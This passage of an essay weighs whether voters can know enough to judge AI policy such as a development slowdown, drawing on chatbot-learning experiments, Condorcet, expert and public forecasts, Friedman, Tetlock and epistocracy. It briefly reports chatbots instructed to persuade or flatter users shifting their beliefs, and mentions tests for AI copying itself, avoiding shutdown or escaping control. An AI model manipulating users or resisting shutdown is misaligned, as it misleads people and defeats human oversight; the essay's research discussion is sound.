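People who do set out to learn can rely on chatbots about as much as on a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had 1,147 people in Britain research subjects such as immigration and climate change, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to the same extent. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the others about 20. In two American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found that ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help from the internet, but about as much as people who used Google. Saving two minutes in twenty is too small a gain to change Downs's calculation much.

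In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher measured the cost of learning in money. Before the November 2024 election, they gave 1,463 Californians a quiz about a ballot measure. Participants could consult either the official voter guide or a chatbot that drew on it. The researchers then asked how much, up to a dollar, each person would want to be paid to answer one more question, under rules that rewarded honest bids. The average was about $0.45. A question took roughly a minute, so people priced their effort at close to $30 an hour.

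The chatbot did not lower that average, but among people who had seen their quiz scores, it cut the price by 6 cents for those who had known little about the measure and by 12 cents for those without a degree. It also raised accuracy on the harder questions from 76% to 89% and made people about half as likely to feel highly certain of a wrong answer. A week later, though, when participants took a similar quiz without either tool, the chatbot and voter-guide groups scored the same. Only about 13% of the voter-guide group had opened the guide again in the meantime, and hardly more of the chatbot group had gone back to the chatbot. Ash and colleagues used a small model from 2024. A current one would probably explain things better, but people would still have to come back to it.

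Most people don't use chatbots to inform their votes. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that up to 13% of eligible British voters used one for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election. In October 2026, 8% of American adults used them for election information, according to a Pew survey (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). A slowdown can't make people engage, yet *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of people in the United States and India who discussed issues such as crime and air quality with a chatbot, concluded that engagement mattered more than the explanations themselves.

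Chatbots may also mislead their users. Luettgau and colleagues tested this by instructing a chatbot to be persuasive, or to flatter users by supporting what they already believed. Neither instruction made users' beliefs less accurate than an ordinary chatbot did. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, however, openly persuasive conversations moved supporters of a basic income against it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. Whichever side is right about the policy, the chatbot led some people away from the truth. The results may differ because Luettgau's British participants were looking up facts, while Velez's American participants were talking to a chatbot that argued for a position. A voter who asks a chatbot what a licensing bill contains is probably less likely to be misled than one who asks it to argue for or against the bill.

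Suspicion of chatbots can make them less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied six beliefs about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. Of the people they first recruited, 93% held at least one. Each participant then discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. After three rounds of conversation, 34% had given up the misconception entirely.

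This is awkward for Caplan, since on his view people who enjoyed their errors should have held on to them. But most of them kept at least part of the belief, and Caplan could say that they would never have started the conversation if the researchers hadn't recruited them.

Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's leaders. Only 22% of this group gave up the misconception, and the average change in belief was 28% smaller. They wrote and argued more, whereas people trying to save effort might have lost interest. This looks more like Caplan's account than Downs's. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

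Orchinik and Rand (2026) report in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a short general warning helps people resist a chatbot trying to change their views. Such warnings are useful against a dishonest chatbot, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's result suggests that they can also make people resist being corrected. On AI risk, people would have a better reason to distrust a chatbot than a photograph of Altman with a politician, because a licensing rule would restrict the companies that make the leading chatbots.

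## Checking whether individual errors cancel out

Most voters will never study AI policy, and chatbots seem unlikely to change that. But a majority can be right even when most of its members know very little, if their mistakes fall in different directions and cancel out. If that happened with AI, the public could decide well without anyone learning much. A slowdown would then be less useful as a time for learning, because study would mostly correct errors that would cancel out in the vote anyway.

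### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the main result in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each member has the same chance of choosing the right one. If that chance is above one half and members err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

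If 1,001 voters are each right 51% of the time, on average about 510 of them choose the right answer, and a majority needs 501. Chance typically moves the number of correct votes by about 16 either way, so a margin of about ten is often too small, but the majority is still right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 such voters, the margin grows to about 100 votes and the typical variation only to 50, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

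By the same arithmetic, if each of the 1,001 voters is right 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip, the majority is right only about 26% of the time. Adding more voters lowers that figure further.

Independence matters just as much. If all 1,001 voters take their answer from one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 60% of the time, and adding more followers doesn't help. Even a small block of followers can have this effect. Suppose 100 people follow the source, while the other 901 judge for themselves and are right 51% of the time. On average, the 901 give the right answer a lead of about 18 votes, which the block of 100 easily overturns when the source is wrong, so the majority is again right only about 60% of the time. The majority would be right more often if the 100 also judged for themselves, even though the source is more reliable than they are.

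The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether requiring a licence for large training runs would reduce the chance of catastrophe. It doesn't apply to the question of how much risk is worth running. It is also about votes, whereas the Hong–Page diversity theorem is about groups searching for solutions to a problem.

People who trust the public despite its ignorance often rely on a looser version. Suppose a million people vote, and 100,000 know the right answer while the rest guess. If the guesses split evenly, the right answer gets about 550,000 votes and wins. But if 56% of the guessers choose the wrong answer, it wins with 504,000. Caplan calls the first case the "miracle of aggregation" and thinks errors usually lean one way. *The Myth of the Rational Voter* relies on a 1996 survey in which the American public differed from economists in consistent directions,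 for example by being more suspicious of foreign trade. Differences in income, job security and ideology did not explain the gap.

### Unstable answers and stable averages

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, provided the best-known evidence that many people's opinions are close to guesses. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, and 10 would have done so by chance. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people gave answers that matched about as well over four years as over two. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the match should have been weaker over the longer gap, so Converse concluded that a small group held firm views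 and most of the others answered almost at random.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague survey questions caused much of the instability. A vague question can lead someone with a steady view to give different answers on different days.

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argue that public opinion as a whole can be sound under either explanation. *The Rational Public* (1992) treats each answer as a person's long-run preference plus temporary noise, so a poll of 1,500 people averages out most of the noise. Page and Shapiro collected fifty years of American polls, including more than 1,100 policy questions that pollsters had repeated in the same words. On 58% of these questions, opinion showed no statistically significant change. Where opinion did change, they could usually trace the change to events and thought it a sensible response.

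A stable average can still be wrong. If most people underrate how fast AI is advancing, every poll will contain the same mistake, which will look like a settled judgment. Page and Shapiro accept that the public can be wrong as a whole when everyone receives the same misleading information. They worry especially about foreign policy, where the government controls much of what people can find out. Frontier AI is similar, since companies hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models.

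### Estimating what an informed public would think

To check whether errors cancel, researchers need to compare public opinion with something. They can't just poll well-informed people, who tend to be richer and better educated than the rest and may want different things. Estimates of enlightened preferences try to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of background:

1. Take a survey that records people's opinions, background and political knowledge, and fit a model such as: probability of support = F(a + bK + cX + dKX). K is knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, X stands for traits such as age, income and party, and F is a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The last term allows knowledge to affect different groups differently.
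2. Set K to 1 for everyone, leave X as it was, and calculate each person's new probability of support.
3. Average the new probabilities and compare the result with actual opinion.

An invented example shows why background matters. Half of a country's adults are under 50. Among them, a fifth are well informed, and 70% of the well informed support requiring a licence for large training runs, against 50% of the rest. Among older adults, two-fifths are well informed, and 50% of the well informed support the licence, against 60% of the rest. Overall support is 55%. A poll of only the well informed would find 57% support, but two-thirds of that group are older, compared with half of all adults. If everyone were well informed, support would be 70% among younger adults and 50% among older ones, or 60% overall. The five-point gap between 55% and 60% is the error that did not cancel out.

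In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels applied the method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed. He estimated that full information would have changed an individual's probability of voting for a given candidate by about ten percentage points on average. Much of this change cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats did almost two points better.

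In a 1998 article and then in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Scott Althaus used factual quizzes to simulate what people would think about policy if they were better informed. The simulated opinion was more progressive than actual opinion on social questions such as abortion, but more doubtful about expanding the government's role. On some questions the majority changed sides. Althaus also noticed that poorly informed people often gave more uniform answers than well-informed people, whereas random guesses would have been widely spread.

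All these estimates assume that informed people hold different opinions from others of the same background because of what they know. People who do well on a politics quiz may also be unusually curious, trust institutions more, or have friends who talk about politics. If the survey doesn't record these traits, the estimated effect of knowledge will include theirs. This would be a serious problem with AI, because many of the people who can explain how developers test a model for dangerous abilities either work in the industry or were worried about AI before they learned about the tests. Teaching a bus driver the same facts might not lead to the same opinions.

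Martin Gilens avoided the problem by giving facts to randomly chosen survey respondents. In one part of *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), some respondents learned that the crime rate had been falling, or that foreign aid took less than one cent of every dollar the US government spent. The first fact reduced support for spending more on prisons, and the second reduced support for cutting aid. Because the facts were assigned at random, differences in curiosity or trust can't explain the result. The facts had their largest effect on people with the most general political knowledge, which suggests that many people who would have counted as informed on a general quiz lacked the relevant fact.

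Gilens's experiment is the best evidence that knowledge itself changes collective opinion. But respondents received one simple, undisputed fact just before they answered, and few facts about AI risk are as easy to state as the size of the foreign aid budget.

### Comparing the public's forecasts with experts'

Forecasts allow a different test, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has collected forecasts about AI since mid-2025. The forecasts come from experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. The experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies.

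If the public differed from experts only at random, its forecasts should be higher than the experts' about as often as they are lower. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared 68 forecasts from the first three surveys. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%. For example, the median member of the public thought that AI would assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the median expert thought 18%.

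This is a clear lean, but the 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, so they are far from being 68 separate tests. The groups also overlap a great deal. If we pick one expert and one member of the public at random, the chance that the expert expects more progress is only 16 percentage points higher than the chance that the member of the public does.

The lean persisted in 2026. The table compares one of the 2025 forecasts with later ones from two Forecasting Research Institute publications, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey that ended in June.

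| Forecast | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles in 2030 | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Share of the group expecting AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 42% | 58% | 70% |

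The public is more pessimistic about AI than the other two groups, but thinks a major disaster is much less likely. Some of this pessimism is about everyday life. Two-thirds of both the public and the experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39% of the public expect it to make people worse at making difficult decisions. So even if a poll finds that most people are uneasy about AI, they may not share the experts' view of the dangers a slowdown is meant to reduce.

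The gap did not close over nine months. In 2025 and 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology like credit cards and 8 is one like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The second survey came before the Hugging Face attack and the September calls for a slower pace, which may have had more effect.

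Members of the public who had forecast more accurately in other studies also didn't hold very different views about AI. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores for some of the public sample, and these correlated only weakly with forecasts about AI, between −0.2 and 0.27. More accurate people expected faster progress on some questions and slower progress on others. General forecasting skill is different from knowledge of AI, but the result makes it less likely that careless answers produced the gap between the public and the experts.

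For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, and people disagreed much more within groups than between them. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes the public's errors will cancel out. But it may be a special case, because economic growth has a long published record, and someone who knows nothing about AI can make a reasonable guess by staying close to it.

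The groups made similar forecasts but favoured different policies. Only 14% of economists supported a job guarantee and 37% a universal basic income, while the public favoured both. The disagreement may come from different values, or from different beliefs about what the programmes would do. Someone who modelled enlightened preferences by treating economists as the informed group could therefore mistake a difference in values for public ignorance.

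The same caution applies to a comparison by the Pew Research Center, in which 22% of American men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 63% of AI experts at companies and 55% of those at universities. This gap between experts and the public is far larger than the panel's, perhaps because the panel's volunteers think about AI more than most people do, or because the questions differed. Public error may explain part of the gap. But whether an effect counts as positive depends on what people value and on who gains, and AI experts have chosen careers that depend on the technology.

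### When the experts are wrong too

So far the experts have served as the standard of accuracy, but many of their own forecasts have proved inaccurate. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares 38 of their forecasts with what happened. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests of AI. But they overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

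The group's median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so many errors canceled out. But a median can't remove an error that most of the group shares, and nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

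The pattern continued in LEAP. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. The public and the superforecasters gave similar answers. OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Two months later, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

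Forecasters' large misses on the pace of AI have mostly been underestimates, as they would be if people shared an error. But one surprise doesn't discredit a forecast of 10%, since one in ten such events should happen, and some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were right or fairly close on four tests and too low by 20 percentage points on a fifth, which measured skill at cyberattacks. Crowd forecasts on a wider range of subjects broadly matched how often events happened in a study of about a million questions, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

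The public seems to make this error more strongly than the experts do, so learning what experts know would probably improve its forecasts, but it would not make them right. Estimates of enlightened preferences use the best-informed people as their standard, so they can't reveal a mistake that those people share. On the Millennium problems, the public's forecast already matched the experts', so such an estimate would have shown almost no change from informing the public.

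## Asking whether anyone can know enough

The argument from unknowledgeability extends these doubts about experts from forecasts to policy, where perhaps nobody has the knowledge needed to decide well. Better incentives could overcome rational ignorance. Friedman pointed out in Cato Unbound that a country could raise the stakes of its elections, or give power to experts and fire or fine them when their policies failed. Neither measure would help if nobody could obtain the knowledge. A slowdown wouldn't help either, unless the extra time produced new evidence.

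### Lippmann's doubts and Dewey's reply

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the classic case in two books. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that modern society is too large and complicated for anyone to observe directly, so people act on simplified pictures of it, which he called stereotypes. They build these pictures from a small sample of information, then notice mainly what fits. People who mistake their picture for fact can't admit that an opponent has seen another side of the same reality. Lippmann wrote that "out of the opposition we make villains and conspiracies" (quoted in Moore, *Architects and Engineers*, 2021).

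In 1922 Lippmann still hoped that independent bureaus of experts could give officials a better picture. By the time of *The Phantom Public* (1925), he thought citizens could not direct policy and could at best step in during a crisis to back one group of insiders against another.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), but he didn't want to leave government to insiders. He argued that experts who live apart from everyone else lose touch with the problems they are meant to solve, and compared them to a shoemaker, who needs the wearer to say where the shoe pinches. Dewey wanted social scientists to keep investigating public problems, and journalists to present the results so that people could discuss them. Supporters of a slowdown hope for something similar. According to Gunn's *Political Epistemology Beyond Democratic Theory* (2021),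 Friedman objects that Dewey never showed why the researchers' and journalists' own pictures of society would be accurate, when they too face more information than they can take in.

### Friedman's argument about policy

Friedman built on Lippmann in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019). He argues that solving a social problem takes four kinds of knowledge: how serious the problem is, what causes it, what would reduce it, and what downsides the solution would have, including unintended ones. The last three depend on understanding why people behave as they do, and people respond to a rule based on how they interpret it.

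Suppose a government requires a licence for training runs above a certain size. One chief executive expects fair treatment and applies. Another expects years of delay and trains several smaller models below the limit. A third suspects that a ban is coming and rushes to finish a large run before the rule takes effect. To predict whether the licence will make AI safer, officials would need to know what each executive believes, and those beliefs come from different books, colleagues and experiences.

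Friedman calls such differences *ideational heterogeneity*. In *Political Epistemology, Technocracy, and Political Anthropology* (2021), his reply to critics, he adds that they have causes of their own, so a forecaster can't treat them as random noise that will average out. But he thinks behaviour can sometimes be predicted, because schools and mass media give people many of the same ideas. He wants researchers to find out case by case how far people's beliefs agree.

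Friedman also thinks learning more can make experts worse judges. The theory they start with determines which facts look relevant to them. They collect facts that fit it, become more confident, and dismiss the rest as implausible. He calls this the *spiral of conviction*. His main example is a group of influential economists who knew of evidence against their view of the 2008 financial crisis but explained it away. A discussion of the book on Econlib adds that experts who escape the spiral are less likely to advise on policy, because that job goes to people willing to prescribe policies. If the remaining experts share a theory, they will err in the same direction, and consulting more of them will help no more than adding voters who all follow one source.

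Voters know too little to be caught in the spiral. But society looks simple to many of them, so they judge politicians by whether they mean well and never ask whether a policy could backfire. Friedman can't say whether dogmatic experts or unsuspecting voters would govern better. He would rather let people solve more problems by leaving. Someone who hates their job needs to understand only their own situation to look for another job, and redistribution could let people afford to leave.

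### The critics' replies

Several critics think people are more predictable than Friedman fears. In Gunn's summary, Robert Reamer argues that a shared language makes its speakers' ideas more alike, and Oscar Larsson argues that social structures have a similar effect. Reiss, a philosopher of social science, thinks predictions of behaviour could in principle improve. But he expects experts to keep disagreeing for other reasons, such as their different visions of a good society.

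Étienne Brown and Zoe Phillips Williams reply that in a desperate situation people may have to gamble on a policy without reliable knowledge. Someone who fears a catastrophe could use this argument to defend a pause, but someone who thinks that only advanced AI will cure a relative's disease could use it to defend going faster.

Moore objects that Friedman's alternative, exit, still requires somebody to design the rules that let people leave, which takes the same foresight as other policies. Somebody also has to decide which problems people can escape individually. A homeowner's flood wall, for example, sends the water onto the neighbours' land. Losing control of an AI system would be even harder to escape than a flood, because there might be nowhere to go, so exit is a poor answer to the risks that a slowdown is meant to reduce.

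Friedman concedes that nobody can know in advance how large policymakers' mistakes will be, so he can't show that policymakers do more harm than good, only that some ways of making policy should work better than others. Another critic, Zeynep Pamuk, asks for evidence of how much difficulty people's varied ideas cause. Research on forecasting provides some evidence, mostly indirect.

### Tetlock's political experts

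In the best-known study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same.

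Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking, rather than in their politics, qualifications or access to secrets. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". They were unusually confident and did worse than chance. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and were less sure of themselves, beat chance and sometimes the simple rules as well. The hedgehogs closely resemble Friedman's dogmatic experts, but the foxes show that people can know a lot about politics without becoming dogmatic.

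Some knowledge does seem to help. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that the undergraduates in the study did much worse than the experts. Gardner and Tetlock think that the benefits of knowledge level off at about the level of an attentive reader of good news outlets, and that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing. If so, citizens could gain most of the available foresight by following the news closely, though most don't.

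Specialists do have an advantage on some subjects. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders. Tetlock and colleagues warn that their samples were small and their measure of expertise was crude. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead.

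Tetlock's studies don't test Friedman's claim directly, because he mostly asked experts what would happen. Someone choosing a policy needs to know what would happen both with it and without it, and only one of the two ever occurs. Experts could be good at predicting events and still be bad at predicting what a licence would change.

### The persuasion tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters underestimated AI, brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Its organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future accurately hold particular views about distant risks. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the first accuracy results in September 2025, 134 of the 172 questions still had no answer.

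Superforecasters and experts on their own subjects were about equally accurate overall. The experts were less wrong about AI, giving the progress that occurred on four tests an average probability of 24.6%, against the superforecasters' 9.7%. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes, and they might not have predicted a sudden break.

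Forecasters' accuracy had no significant relationship with their beliefs about existential risk, so a voter can't yet use these scores to choose between the more worried forecasters and the less worried ones. The next questions will resolve in 2030, long after a one-year slowdown would have ended.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Forecasters in the tournament had disagreed widely about AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The two groups disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks they read background material, debated online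 and on video calls, and revised their forecasts.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Median chance that AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Median year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

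The sceptics hardly changed their forecasts. The concerned group's forecast changed by five percentage points, but three of the six members who lowered theirs attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. The two groups started from different assumptions, for instance about how quickly the world usually changes.

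Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would shift their forecasts, preferably by 2030. One of the best was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks a fairly informative crux has a one-in-five chance of being answered yes. If it is, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 3.4%, and if it isn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4%. Either way, the sceptic has responded to the evidence but remains far from an estimate of 20%.

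This is discouraging for anyone who expects time and argument to bring agreement. Few voters will spend 31 hours on AI risk, let alone 80. But the study involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and people with weaker opinions might change their views more. People might also agree on a policy without agreeing on the odds. One participant saw "no difference in the policy response" between a 1% and a 25% chance of a disaster that would kill most of humanity.

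Forecasters also agree that rapid AI progress is dangerous, though they disagree about how much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. These figures don't measure what a deliberate slowdown would achieve, since progress might be slow because AI turned out to be hard to improve.

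Events may narrow disagreement faster than debate does. On the Forecasting Research Institute's scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, the gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster roughly halved in the nine months to spring 2026. That question was about impact rather than catastrophe, so it is only roughly comparable to the 2023 debate. But the sceptics in that debate had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would sway them more than theory. A slowdown would give researchers time to look for such abilities in existing models, but it would also postpone the more capable models that might demonstrate them most clearly.

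### What follows if the argument is sound

If nobody can foresee a policy's effects, experts have no better claim to decide than anyone else. Reiss (2019) makes a related case in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, concluding that social science experts "need to be kept in check, not given more power". The argument is much weaker against engineers who test models. They can find out whether a system resists being shut down without predicting how anyone will respond to a law, but they can't learn from those tests what effect a licence would have.

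The argument also casts doubt on whether people can know enough even to choose a reliable source. In an abstract that Kling quotes in *Jeffrey Friedman on expertise in public policy*, Friedman argues that even if someone has the expertise to solve a complex political problem, the rest of us probably can't tell who that is.

One response is to rely less on prediction. Gardner and Tetlock recommend small experiments and cautious steps, and they want advocates of a policy to state beforehand what results they expect and what would make them admit they were wrong. Congress could treat a 14-day wait before developers use a new model to build the next one as such an experiment, and let the rule expire after a year unless members voted to renew it. Officials could then watch how companies responded instead of guessing, so the extra time would be useful even if voters learned nothing about AI.

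But people can learn from mistakes only if they notice them and survive them. A government can lift a pause that does too much harm, but it may be unable to recover control of a system that has escaped. This favours slowing down, though delay can do permanent harm too. Patients may die before AI helps to find a treatment, and a country that loses its lead may never regain it. A one-year trial of a rule would also reveal its drawbacks much more clearly than its main benefit, preventing a catastrophe, because a year without one is likely with or without the rule.

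## Weighing proposals to give the knowledgeable more power

On many questions, some people know more than others. Someone who knows how developers test a model, for example, is better placed to judge a bill about testing. But epistocracy has little to offer if nobody can foresee what a policy will do, and whether knowing more entitles anyone to more power is a separate question. Plato wanted philosophers to rule outright, while modern epistocrats would mostly keep elections and civil liberties but change who votes or how votes are counted.

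### The defendant and the incompetent jury

The philosopher Jason Brennan is the best-known living defender of epistocracy. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, asks readers to imagine three juries. One ignores the evidence and convicts anyway, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks that the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even one that happens to be correct. It would be no answer that the same jurors had decided other cases well. Brennan then applies the same reasoning to elections:

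1. It is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects seriously, through an incompetent decision or one made by incompetent people. Brennan calls this the *competence principle*.
2. Elections lead to decisions of this kind, and people who voted the other way have to live with them.
3. Electorates often decide incompetently, so universal suffrage is unjust in practice.
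4. Limiting the vote to competent people may be unjust too, because reasonable people disagree about who is competent, but it is a smaller injustice.
5. Epistocracy is therefore permissible, and preferable to democracy, if it also works better.

Brennan admits that nobody knows whether it would work better, and suggests trying it first in one American state, preferably one with fairly little corruption, such as New Hampshire.

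The comparison with juries is weak in practice because a court can find twelve attentive people and dismiss those who show bias, but nobody knows how to screen millions of voters without giving somebody dangerous power over elections. The competence principle also holds experts to its standard in each high-stakes decision separately, so a regulator with an excellent record would still wrong people by limiting training runs without good grounds. If Jeffrey Friedman is right that nobody can predict how companies will respond to a licence, voters who had passed an exam would also fail to meet this standard.

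The same reasoning may apply to AI companies. Brennan defends the principle partly by arguing that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk. A company that trains a model it may be unable to control also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, although the company uses no force.

### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund agrees with Brennan that some political decisions are better than others and that some citizens are better judges of them, but he denies that this gives those citizens a right to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he imagines Bryan Caplan saying that economists know best and should therefore have more votes, and answers, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know which diet would suit you and still have no right to impose it.

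Brennan replies that his argument relies only on the reverse claim, that incompetence disqualifies people from power. We can stop an untrained person from performing surgery without thinking that surgeons may operate on anyone they like. This answers the slogan, but once some citizens lose their votes, the rest decide for everyone, and somebody still has to justify that to the people who can no longer vote.

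Estlund thinks the justification for giving the knowledgeable more power must be acceptable from every qualified point of view, which includes many mistaken views but not crazy or vicious ones. Reasonable people can agree that some voters are incompetent and still disagree about where to draw the line. Brennan compares this with the voting age. Some 17-year-olds know more than many adults, so any cut-off is open to reasonable objection, yet few people consider the voting age a terrible injustice. The comparison is imperfect, because almost everyone reaches 18 without passing a test, whereas an adult who kept failing one might never vote. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system.

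### Extra votes for the educated

John Stuart Mill proposed plural voting, in which every adult has at least one vote and better-educated people have more. In an 1859 pamphlet he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, treats this as the hardest version of epistocracy to answer, because it keeps the benefit of many perspectives and because education is much easier to identify than wisdom.

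Estlund answers with the *demographic objection*. Educated people may share other traits that make their judgment worse, and these could outweigh the benefit of their education.

Suppose that a tenth of voters have a technical qualification in AI, and that 35% of them support requiring a licence for large training runs, compared with 55% of everyone else. With equal votes, the proposal passes with 53%. If each qualified voter has five votes, it fails with 48%. The extra votes may have improved the decision if qualified voters oppose the licence because they know that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but they have probably made it worse if those voters oppose it because it threatens their jobs. We can't tell which reason applies from their qualification alone.

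An epistocrat could give extra votes only to a subset of educated people with the same mix of race, class and gender as the population. Estlund replies that officials can correct only for traits they can measure. The chosen group might still have a higher share of racists than the population, or share some harmful trait that nobody has thought of. On his view, he doesn't have to prove this, because it is enough that a reasonable person could suspect it.

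That standard is easy to meet, and Estlund accepts that the same kind of doubt prevents anyone from defending equal votes on the ground that they produce wiser decisions. With AI, though, the suspected bias is less speculative, since many of the qualified voters would earn their living from the industry. Another possible bias is that people who know a lot about politics may reason about it in more partisan ways. Gibbons calls this the problem of epistocratic irrationality, but argues that epistocrats can overcome it.

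### An exam for voters

Restricted suffrage would take the vote away from people who can't show they are competent. Brennan discusses an exam, much like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates. Anyone who failed could study and try again.

Brennan himself describes someone the exam would wrongly exclude. Sally knows nothing about the candidates, but she knows her sister is clever and reasonable, and votes as her sister advises. If citizens need only enough knowledge to pick a reliable source, Sally is competent, but she would still fail the exam.

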